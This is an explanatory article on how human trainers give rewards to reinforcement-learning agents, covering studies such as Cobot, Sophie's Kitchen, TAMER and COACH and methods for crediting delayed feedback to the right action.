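# How people give reward when they teach a learning agent, and what this means for learning from human feedback

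## What is reward supposed to do when a person teaches a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. In most applications, a programmer writes a rule that produces the reward, such as a point for winning a game or a deduction for crashing a simulated car. A person can also watch the agent and give the reward by hand, with a key, a slider or a spoken "good". Researchers have trained chat programs, game characters and robots this way since about 2000. The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives the reward a fairly exact meaning. Most people who give rewards by hand have never heard of that meaning, so experiments are needed to find out whether their rewards fit it anyway.

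Human feedback is any positive or negative signal that a person gives a learner about its behaviour. People usually call the positive signals rewards and the negative ones punishments, but in the mathematics a punishment is a negative reward.

### A dog, a path and a garden

Take a person who has to train a virtual dog to walk along a path to the door of a house and to stay out of the garden. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed this task, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used it again in a larger set of experiments. The world has nine tiles:

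| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

The correct walk is up, up, right, right. After each step, the participant moves a slider with five marked points: a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and a few treats. The task does not continue until the participant responds. The researchers coded the slider from −1 to +1, with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

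Reinforcement learning describes such a scene with a few terms, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook sets out in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. To illustrate them with numbers, we can first suppose that a programmer fixes the reward instead of the human trainer: +1 for stepping into the house, −1 for stepping onto a garden tile, and 0 for any other step.

A state is the situation the agent is in, here one of the nine tiles. An action is a step to a neighbouring tile, and on the start tile the dog has two of them, up and right. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the target policy, the one the teacher wants, chooses "up" on the start tile with probability 1. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a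 reward loses a tenth of its worth for every step of waiting, so the return of the correct walk, seen from the start, is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and the textbook calls such an agent myopic. A myopic dog on the tile above the start would have no reason to prefer going up to going back down, since both steps score 0 and the +1 at the door comes only after further steps.

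The action value Q is the expected return from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose two dogs behave alike everywhere except on the start tile. The trained dog goes up and follows the path. The careless dog goes right and cuts through two garden tiles, for rewards of −1, −1, 0 and +1. For both dogs, going up from the start has an action value of 0.729, and going right has an action value of −1 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 = −1.171.

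The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the situation, which is the return the learner can expect if it behaves as it usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) writes this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For the careless dog, going up has an advantage of 0.729 − (−1.171) = 1.9. For the trained dog, the same step has the same action value but an advantage of 0, because that dog goes up anyway. The advantage therefore changes with the dog's habits.

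### Four assumptions in one number

The programmer's numbers in this example are one-step rewards, which score only the step just taken and leave the learner to add up later consequences. The first three steps of the correct walk therefore get a reward of 0, although the dog cannot reach the door without them. The learner calculates their value by carrying the +1 backwards from the door, which gives the four steps action values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

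Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell an agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, they write that an agent learning chess should get its reward for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. A trainer who praises a dog for each correct step along a path goes against this advice, but is doing what most people would call teaching.

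An algorithm that accepts a person's signal as a one-step reward assumes four things about it:

1. The feedback is immediate. It comes right after the step it concerns, so credit assignment (deciding which earlier action or actions a piece of feedback is about) involves no guesswork.
2. It scores only the last step. Turning right at the corner of the path earns nothing in itself, however much it helps.
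3. It stays the same for the same action. The theory allows for chance, so a step may earn a treat on some occasions and nothing on others, but the odds depend on the tile and the step. They do not depend on how the dog behaved yesterday.
4. It is a quantity to maximise. Two treats beat one, and enough treats make up for a scolding.

A trainer can break any one of these without breaking the others. Someone who reacts a second late breaks only immediacy. Someone who gives treats generously in the first week and sparingly in the second, once the dog knows the way, breaks constancy. And a trainer may use praise to mean "correct" without intending the dog to collect as much of it as possible. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer who knows the trainer's reaction time can shift each signal back to the step it was about, but this won't help if the trainer uses reward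 for one purpose and the algorithm is designed for another.

The assumption about maximising involves the most theory. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. For a programmer, this is partly a design rule, since they can rewrite the reward if the agent exploits it. Trainers who give reward with a slider usually haven't designed it this way. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) therefore separates two standards of success. The agent has a learning objective, such as the largest possible sum of future human reward. The trainer has a task objective, such as getting a dog to the door, which the agent cannot access. An agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task, as happened many times in Knox and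 Stone's experiments.

### How people came to supply the reward

The idea appeared early in computer games. A technical report by Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) describes *Creatures*, a home-entertainment program in which players raised small two-legged animals called Norns. Clicking on a Norn's nose tickled it, and clicking on its rear slapped it. *Nine hours to live in Eden*, in Times Higher Education, explained that this was how players taught a Norn right from wrong.

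The best-documented early research project is Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talked and played with words. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) and a 2001 conference paper, *Cobot*, report what happened when LambdaMOO users were allowed to train it. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, among them staying silent, proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other and starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugs and spankings, which users already exchanged in text, also counted, but carried less weight. Cobot credited each signal to its most recent action, and a standard algorithm then passed the credit back to earlier situations and actions, just as it would with a programmed reward.

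Isbell and colleagues had people give the reward because nobody could write down in advance when a joke or an introduction would be welcome in a busy chat room, and any such rules would soon become outdated. The algorithms needed only a number, which could come from any source. Later researchers added that almost anyone can judge behaviour, including people who cannot program and people who could not perform the task themselves. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of piloting a helicopter, which many people can assess but few can demonstrate. Animal training also suggested that the approach could work, since trainers have taught dogs to guide the blind with little more than positive and negative signals.

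The substitution also looked natural because psychologists have often assumed that praise and blame from other people act through the same learning mechanisms as rewards from the environment, as Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Social is special*. If a child learns from a parent's smile in the same way as from a sweet apple, then a person who rewards a learning agent can be treated like any other source of reward.

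Cobot gave early reason to doubt that average reward shows how well an agent has learned from people. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 instances of reward or punishment from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. It learned well for a few devoted trainers. One user liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose them with probability 0.99. Yet average reward fell over the five months, which in an ordinary experiment would mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations: users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied users stopped responding. The logs support the second explanation better. The two trainers the researchers singled out gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked, whereas the researchers said the change in tastes was hard to quantify.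 Under either explanation, users no longer gave the same feedback for the same action, so average reward no longer measured Cobot's success.

### Live feedback, ratings and comparisons

Cobot's users and the dog's trainers give feedback live, while the agent acts. The agent receives each response as a number with a timestamp. The timestamp matters because it is often the only indication of which action the person had in mind.

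To give a rating, the person scores a finished piece of behaviour, such as a whole walk through the grid or a whole written answer. That removes most of the doubt about what the score refers to, but it leaves open how much each step contributed. In a comparison, the person sees two clips or two answers and picks the better one, so the learner gets no number and has to infer a reward from many choices. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparisons have become so common that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is often used as a synonym for learning from preferences. However, most experiments on how people give reward used live feedback.

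### How often, and about what

With live feedback it is easy to run two questions together. One is how often the person responds: after every step, or now and then. The other is what the response means: a score for that step alone, or a judgement of where the step leads. Someone can press a button after every single step and still not be giving one-step rewards. In the grid, all four combinations are possible:

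| | Scores the step alone | Judges where the step leads |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 0, 0, 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +1 |
| Now and then | One treat at the door and no response before it | One "good dog" at the corner, for turning towards the door |

The trainer who gives a single treat at the door is closer to the textbook than the one who conscientiously praises each step.

Some arithmetic shows what the confusion costs. Suppose a very careful trainer judges each step by its consequences and moves the slider to the exact action values: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A learner that takes these for one-step rewards, with γ = 0.9, computes the return of the walk as

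0.729 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9² × 0.9 + 0.9³ × 1 = 2.916,

which is four times the correct figure. The trainer had already looked ahead to the door, the learner looks ahead again, and the sum counts the treat at the end once for every step that led to it. Inflation alone would be harmless if it affected all routes equally. It does not, and numbers of this kind can even make it pay to walk back and forth and never go in. A myopic learner has no such trouble with the same trainer. On the start tile it compares 0.729 for going up with −1.171 for going right, and goes up.

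Knox and Stone built their 2009 learning method, TAMER, on this reading. They argued that an attentive trainer can weigh an action's long-term effects before responding, so the response already labels the action as good or bad, and a person's feedback is "not an exact replacement" for a reward function. TAMER therefore learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. At that stage, Knox and Stone were assuming that trainers look ahead. Their good results show that the assumption is workable, but not that people really do look ahead.

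MacGlashan and colleagues found more direct evidence that frequent feedback need not be one-step reward. They also had people train a virtual dog on a grid, and asked for a response after every action. Participants tended to reward a particular step if the dog had behaved badly in earlier rounds and to punish the same step if it had behaved well, which they would not have done if they were scoring the step alone.

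The difference between scoring a step and judging its consequences also won't show up in every task. If the dog had only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever, the two would coincide. Ho and colleagues similarly point out that no one can tell incentives from signals in a single choice. An experimenter needs a task with several steps, and has to keep one step fixed while changing what came before it or what it leads to.

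## Do people reward what the agent has done or what it should do next?

In standard reinforcement learning, a reward is always for something that has already happened. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people also use reward this way when they teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Most participants seem to have given at least one anticipatory reward, which is a reward given before an action to steer the learner towards it.

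### Sophie's kitchen

The experiment used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake. She stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. To bake the cake, she has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and she can hold only one object at a time. The example solution in Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), has 28 actions. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each.

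At first Sophie acts more or less at random. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters. The game then gives her a reward of −1, resets the kitchen and starts a new attempt. Every state before the goal gives her a reward of −0.04, which encourages short solutions.

The player gives a reward by dragging the mouse up, which draws a green box, or down, which draws a red one. Releasing the button sends a reward between −1 and +1. Sophie keeps acting in the meantime. The player can direct the reward at an object by starting the drag on it, which makes the object light up. The instructions compared this to saying "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm ignored the object and treated the reward like any other. The researchers had included the option only to learn what players were trying to communicate.

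Eighteen people from the campus community took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all novices. Their pay depended partly on how well Sophie could bake the cake alone afterwards. Under the instructions, they could not tell Sophie what to do and were "only allowed to give Sophie feedback". All but one taught her the task, but a software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

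### Rewards for an empty bowl

If players had used object rewards as feedback, they should have rewarded the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object rewards were for that object. This is weak evidence that they were rewarding what she should do next, because slow reactions would have the same effect. A player who praises Sophie for using the flour after she has moved on to the eggs is also rewarding an object other than the one she last used.

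Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which a reward could only be about a future action. They counted positive rewards for the bowl or the tray when it was empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. No good solution includes putting an empty bowl back on the shelf, so the reward could hardly be praise for doing that. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) explain in an early write-up, also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, that they did not count the other objects because some players had Sophie put things away after use, so a reward for the flour on the shelf might be praise for tidying up.

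Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one reward to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. For more than half of the players, these made up a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next, or had tried to but it "didn't seem to work". Others said they had not understood what an object reward would mean to her.

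Late feedback could account for some of the shelf rewards, though it explains them less well than it explains the first figure. Sophie might pick up the bowl and put it straight back, so that praise for picking it up arrives when the bowl is on the shelf again. After a successful cake, the game also returns an empty tray to the shelf, and a person could reward the tray there as late praise for the cake. Thomaz and colleagues do not report these cases separately, so the interviews are better evidence than the counts that most of the shelf rewards were guidance.

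The interface is a more serious worry because players sent ordinary rewards by clicking on the same picture, so some may have hit an object by accident. The phrase "this is what I'm talking about" also sounds like an invitation to point at things, and players had no other way to point. Still, players tried to direct Sophie even though the instructions described every message as feedback and ruled out telling her what to do. Plausibly, people want to direct a learner and will use whatever tool comes closest to letting them.

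The experiment doesn't show how often people use an ordinary reward, with no object attached, to guide the next action. Neither the researcher nor the algorithm can distinguish a plain +1 given in advance from praise for the previous action. We therefore know that 15 out of 18 people tried to guide Sophie with object rewards, but not what share of all their rewards were meant to guide future actions.

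### What the algorithm does with an early reward

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every state. After each step, it corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in s′. The learning rate α scales each correction. Thomaz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and a discount factor of γ = 0.75.

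Suppose that training has just begun, that all estimates are still 0, and that we can ignore the small cost of 0.04 per step. Sophie picks up the eggs and puts them back on the shelf, which returns the kitchen to its starting state. The player wants her to take the bowl next, so the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1 before she moves. The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, which was putting the eggs back:

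0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of taking the bowl stays at 0. The error then spreads backwards. The next time Sophie picks up the eggs, she reaches a state whose best action has a value of 0.3, so picking up the eggs gains value too:

0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675

At the start of an attempt, Sophie now rates the eggs above the bowl. If she puts the eggs back again and the player again urges her towards the bowl, the value of putting the eggs back rises to about 0.53. Each time this happens, Sophie learns to keep handling the eggs, although the player is trying to direct her to the bowl.

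An early reward does less harm when the last action was right. If Sophie has just turned back to the shelf to fetch the tray, a reward meant for picking it up strengthens that useful turn. This may help explain how 17 of the 18 players succeeded despite the misdirected rewards.

### How players adapted to Sophie

Thomaz and colleagues' players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall, because Cobot's users had given less feedback as the months went by.

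Players said in the interviews that they had gradually realised their feedback was helping, even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described her as a "stage" learner who improved in jumps. This describes Q-learning in this game fairly well, since the effects of earlier rewards become visible mainly when the agent starts a new attempt. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that players gave more rewards as they came to understand the learner. A simpler explanation also fits the same counts. Most rewards were positive, and a player who prefers to praise will find more to praise as Sophie improves.

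By contrast, many players tried object rewards in the first quarter of the session but had given them up by the last, because they noticed no difference from ordinary rewards. The algorithm did ignore the object, so the decline doesn't show that players had stopped wanting to guide Sophie.

### Giving guidance its own channel

In the follow-up experiments, Thomaz changed the agent to suit the players. She replaced object rewards with a separate guidance message. Players could right-click an object to mark it with a yellow square, which meant "Pay attention to this!" Sophie now paused for 1.5 seconds before every action. If a guidance message arrived during the pause, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved the object. Otherwise she chose by her learned values as before. In the egg example, a yellow square on the bowl would have made Sophie pick up the bowl without changing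 the value of putting the eggs back.

Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself on a simplified version of the task, half of them with guidance at every opportunity. The guided agents needed 39% fewer actions. She then recruited new players for the guidance version and compared them with a group who could give only feedback:

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
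| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and halving the number of actions is a large gain. However, Thomaz counted actions, not minutes, and a 1.5-second pause per action adds up to about nine minutes over 368 actions. She mentions random assignment for her later online experiments but not for this one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gain also doesn't show what players in the first experiment meant by their rewards, because hints about the next object would help any learner that explores at random, even if nobody had ever tried to give them through the reward.

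Thomaz next gave players a way to see when Sophie needed help. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action she was considering, so several glances meant she was undecided. Thomaz tested this online with a shorter task. Players who saw the glances gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% among players who did not see them. When she had three or fewer, the figures were 79% and 85% (cases with exactly three options count in both groups). Thomaz concludes that the glances helped people to give guidance when it was needed. But each glance also lengthened the pause before Sophie acted, while the pause in the version without glances was always the same length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra time players had to respond when Sophie was undecided.

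Punishment can also be partly about what the learner should do next, as Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*. When a parent says "no" to a child who has just picked up a knife, the parent usually wants the child to put it down and not pick it up again. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the value of the punished action but does nothing to undo its effects.

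In the new version, Sophie responded to any reward below −0.25 by reversing her last action if she could. For example, she could turn back or put down what she had just picked up, but she could not remove eggs from the batter once she had added them. Thomaz compared this version with the ordinary agent in an online experiment with 97 players. The average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first successful cake fell from 209 to 165. The total number of actions fell by 12%, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that undoing actions prevents failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shortens training overall.

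### Has anyone found the same thing since?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the shelf test. Thomaz's own follow-ups don't count as one because they dropped object rewards and added the phrase "after Sophie does an action" to the instructions for giving feedback.

Later researchers mostly took the finding as a starting point. Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied training a robot with rewards for past actions and separate guidance for future ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists such systems for the robots Nao and Leonardo. These projects show that a guidance channel can be built into a robot, but they do not test whether people without one would use reward for guidance.

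*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trial that compared people who evaluated an agent's behaviour with people who gave it informative advice, such as which action to take. The advisers were more accurate, kept helping for longer and gave more advice per episode. This fits the idea that people like to direct a learner, but it does not show that they will use reward to give directions when reward is all they have. The main evidence for that claim is still the 18 players in Sophie's Kitchen.

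*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) reports the same tendency in informal tests of TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's feedback. This is the closest thing to a second, independent observation, but Breazeal also worked on Sophie's Kitchen, and the paper gives no counts. Knox and colleagues interpret the behaviour differently, suggesting that people may be judging what the learner seems to intend, just as someone who sees a dog inching towards a steak will scold it before it has done anything wrong.

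The MIT Media Lab's summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, similarly describes guidance as encouragement for future actions "that seem likely to happen". This explanation fits the first experiment poorly, because Sophie did not yet glance at objects before choosing one. Players who rewarded the empty bowl therefore had little sign that she was about to take it, and probably rewarded it because they wanted her to.

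The difference affects what an engineer should build. A wish about the next action should influence the learner's choice, as the yellow square does. A reaction to an intended action judges that action, so the learner can store it as ordinary feedback if it knows which action the person had in mind. Knox and colleagues built a prototype for the second case with a robot called Nexi, which announced its next movement aloud, for example "left" or "right", while carrying out the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for judging the current movement and another for the announced one. Such a robot could learn to avoid a dangerous action without ever performing it, but Knox and colleagues had not yet compared the prototype with ordinary TAMER.

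The extra buttons let the trainer specify whether a signal is about the present action or the planned one. The trainer still takes time to react, so Knox and colleagues had to spread the credit for each press over several recent actions or announcements.

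## How late does feedback come, and how can it be matched to the right action?

Trainers send a signal a little after the action it is about, even when they know exactly which action that is. Suppose someone is teaching a toy car to follow a painted line and presses a button to punish it. The delay may be reaction time, since the person has to see the car swerve, decide that this is bad and press the button. Or the person may have seen the swerve at once but waited to find out whether the car would steer back. Or the car may have steered very slightly wrong at every step without swerving, so nobody could see the mistake until it was well off the line.

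Reaction time is short and varies within limits, so an engineer can estimate and correct for it. A delay from waiting or slow build-up depends on the person's patience and on how fast the errors grow, so it has no typical length. The last action before the press may even be good, if the car has just begun to steer back when the person gives up on it.

### How long do people take to react?

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in live training at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, citing Knox's doctoral thesis. In TAMER, Knox and Stone gave no credit to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before a feedback signal, and supported this limit with William Hockley's 1984 study of how fast people respond in visual searches. The upper limit is harder to set than the lower one, because judging a learner can take longer than spotting something on a screen.

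Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, used longer delays. Their 50 participants rated game-playing agents continuously by hovering a mouse over a window. The researchers shifted every rating back by two seconds in a bowling game and by one second in two maze games, delays they had chosen by trying the games themselves. In the bowling game a single action sets up a whole roll, so the two seconds probably include some waiting to see where the ball goes.

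One figure for 50 people is also a compromise. In hide-and-seek, one of the maze games, participants who reacted faster in a separate clicking test tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these participants' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. That is plausible, but participants who did well on tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together also trained better agents, so speed may not be the only reason.

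A robot can add its own delay. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to teach the robot Nexi five ways of moving around an object, such as approaching it or turning away. Nexi needed time to accelerate whenever it changed its action, so the trainer could still be watching the old movement after the program had switched to the new one, and praise for the old movement was credited to the new one. The team therefore made turns last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to see what they were judging. But Knox and Stone point out that slowing the steps may change the character of a task, and is impossible with a helicopter in flight.

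Designers have settled on quite different figures:

| System | Delay the designers assumed |
|---|---|
| TAMER in the game Mountain Car (2009) | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| TAMER on the robot Nexi | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds |
| TAMER's reward model in a grid world (2014) | 0.15 to 0.4 seconds |
| Deep TAMER, a version with a neural network (2018) | 0.2 to 4 seconds |
| GUIDE | 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the game |

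These are settings, not measurements of the people who did the training. The differences between them matter because a method that uses the wrong half-second will reliably credit the wrong action.

### How TAMER divides the credit

If an action lasts several seconds, the latest one is usually the right one to credit. Knox and Stone did this in Tetris, where the agent made less than one move per second. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, and it chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds. By the time a person had pressed a key, the car had taken at least one more action and often several. For such tasks, TAMER assigns credit as follows:

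1. The designer chooses a probability density f over delays. A uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, for example, treats every delay in that range as equally likely and rules out all others.
2. When a signal arrives, the program calculates for each recent step the probability that the signal was about it. If the step began b seconds ago and ended e seconds ago, this probability is the integral of f from e to b, which is the area under the density between those two times.
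3. Every step starts with a label of 0. The program multiplies the signal by the step's probability and adds the result to its label.
4. Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the program passes it on with its finished label as a training example for the model that predicts the trainer's feedback.

The shares of each signal add up to 1, because Knox and Stone assume that every signal is about exactly one step. They expected this to be wrong at times, but thought the effect would be small since the credit goes to several neighbouring steps anyway. (The labels belong to the later version of TAMER. In the 2009 version, the program compared each signal with the model's prediction for a weighted mix of the recent steps.)

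In their grid world, Knox and Stone used a uniform density of delays from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, which is 1/(0.4 − 0.15) = 4 per second. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the trainer sends +1 exactly at the end of a step, the latest step covers the last 0.2 seconds. Only delays between 0.15 and 0.2 seconds fall within it, so its share of the credit is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The step before it covers the time from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds ago and gets 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the trainer sent the reward halfway through a step instead, the current step would get nothing, the previous step would get 0.6, and the one before that would get 0.4.

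When signals follow each other closely, a step's label can include feedback meant for another step. Suppose the agent takes steps A, B and C. The trainer likes A and sends +1 at the end of B, then dislikes B and sends −1 at the end of C. Step A ends up with a label of 0.8 and step B with 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Both signs are right, but step C already has a label of −0.2, although the trainer has not judged it yet.

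When an agent acts several times a second, neighbouring steps often contain the same action in nearly the same situation, so crediting the wrong step hardly matters. The harmful errors occur mostly when the action changes. Knox and colleagues had their robot, Nexi, repeat its previous action when two actions had the same predicted reward, partly to reduce the number of changes the trainer could misjudge.

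More training also averages out some of the errors, but only if different actions follow the one the trainer meant. If the toy car always brakes after a good turn, braking will get some of the praise for the turn every time.

TAMER's method fails when the real delay falls outside the range the density covers. In the example with 0.2-second steps, a trainer who takes 0.7 seconds to respond is judging an action three or four steps back, and that action gets no credit. Widening the density, as in Deep TAMER, reduces this risk but spreads the credit over more steps. If a press comes at the end of a 0.2-second step, a uniform density from 0.2 to 4 seconds gives each of 19 steps about 5% of the credit. The right step is almost certainly among them, but the label gives very little information about which one it is.

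### Fixed shifts and eligibility traces

A simpler method is to credit each signal to the action d steps before it. The shift in GUIDE works this way, as does part of COACH, the learning algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues. They tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and set d to 6, a delay of 0.198 seconds.

That is the very bottom of their own range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. To reach older actions, COACH adds an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions that fades by a constant factor λ at every step. An action k steps further back than the shift gets a weight of λᵏ. With 0.2-second steps, a shift of one step and, for illustration, λ = 0.5, the three methods treat a signal at the end of a step like this:

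| Time before the signal | TAMER, uniform from 0.15 to 0.4 s | Shift of one step | Shift of one step and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 s | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 s | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 s | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total over all steps | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the trainer's delays follow TAMER's density, the fixed shift credits the right step in 80% of such cases. It has only one number to set, and it works well for a person whose timing is steady. When the delay varies between signals, though, the shift gives the whole signal to the wrong step, whereas TAMER would give that step only part of it.

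The trace can handle longer delays, but it also rewards or punishes every action between the right one and the signal. MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for ordinary signals of +1 and −1. An action's weight then halves for about every 0.45 seconds further back it occurred, and roughly 60% of the total credit falls between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the signal. For a special reward of +4 they used λ = 0.9999, which still gives an action from two minutes earlier about 70% of the full weight. The TurtleBot learned each of its behaviours in less than two minutes, so a +4 rewarded nearly everything it had done in the session.

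This was useful for one kind of lesson. The trainer first taught the TurtleBot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave +4 on arrival. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this lesson, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected, because it credits only actions from the last fraction of a second. The only trainer was one of the researchers, and they give no success rates. Still, the comparison shows that a short window is a limitation when the trainer wants to reward a whole sequence.

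Neither method works well when the trainer waits before giving feedback. If the toy car drifts for two seconds and has begun to steer back when the punishment comes, a fixed shift may punish only the steering back. The trace also punishes the drift, but less than the steering back, because it always gives the most weight to the most recent eligible action.

Continuous ratings avoid the problem of timing a button press, but they still lag behind the action. More recent work with such ratings has concentrated on a different problem, which is that a person's standards can shift over ten minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) turned the ratings of GUIDE's 50 participants into comparisons. Within each window of ten consecutive ratings, or five seconds, it compared every pair of moments and counted the higher-rated one as better, unless the difference was under 5% of the scale. These comparisons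 protect the learner from shifting standards, but they can't correct a rating that is a second late, because the method then compares the wrong two moments.

### What does it cost to ignore the delay?

Cobot and Sophie both credited each signal to the latest action. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this harms learning, using a program in place of the human trainer. An agent had to find a goal five squares from its starting point in an eight-by-eight maze. The simulated trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer and −1 otherwise. In the version with delays, each signal had a 30% chance of coming at once, a 60% chance of coming one step late and a 10% chance of coming two steps late. A learner that treats every signal as immediate therefore credits the right move only 30% of the time.

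One agent learned by DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, from the maze's own rewards: +1 at the goal and a small penalty per step. A second agent added the trainer's signals to those rewards as if they were immediate. It did better than the first when feedback came without delay, but only about as well when feedback lagged by one or two steps. These maze results show a lost benefit, which is weaker than the claim by Arakawa and colleagues that delayed feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" on a learner that ignores the delay.

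Arakawa and colleagues' algorithm, DQN-TAMER, keeps the predicted human feedback separate from the values it learns from the maze, and combines the two only when it chooses a move. It also spreads each feedback signal over recent moves, assuming that delays of zero, one and two steps are equally likely. The researchers deliberately made this assumption wrong, yet the algorithm still beat the others. A rough guess about the delay may therefore be good enough, although some of the advantage could come from keeping the two kinds of reward separate. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which a small robot car detected approval and disapproval from a face, and the researchers did not vary the delay.

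### When people wait before they step in

A random lag of up to two steps is a reasonable model of reaction time, but not of a person who waits to see whether the learner will recover. The most direct recent work on this kind of delay is on takeovers, in which a person supervising a robot or a simulated car takes control when something goes wrong.

A takeover, like a punishment, suggests that the learner's recent behaviour was bad. Unlike a score of −1, it also shows the learner what to do instead, because the person then drives. When the person does nothing, the learner may be doing well, or the person may be tolerating small mistakes.

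*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives several reasons why takeovers come late. Supervisors get distracted, they trust a good learner to recover by itself, and some errors become noticeable only after they accumulate. Late takeovers limit what the learner can learn. If a supervisor always takes over just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on the road.

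In their model, the supervisor privately assigns a cost to every step, adds up the costs over a window of recent steps, and takes over when the sum exceeds a threshold α. An attentive supervisor has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a high α. Suppose a car drifts and each step of the drift costs 0.2. With α = 1, the supervisor takes over at the sixth step, when the sum reaches 1.2. With α = 3, the supervisor takes over only at the sixteenth step, although the car has been making the same mistake all along. If each step costs only 0.05, the sum over a window of about 30 steps never exceeds roughly 1.5, so the supervisor with α = 3 never takes over. A single grave error can push the sum past either threshold immediately.

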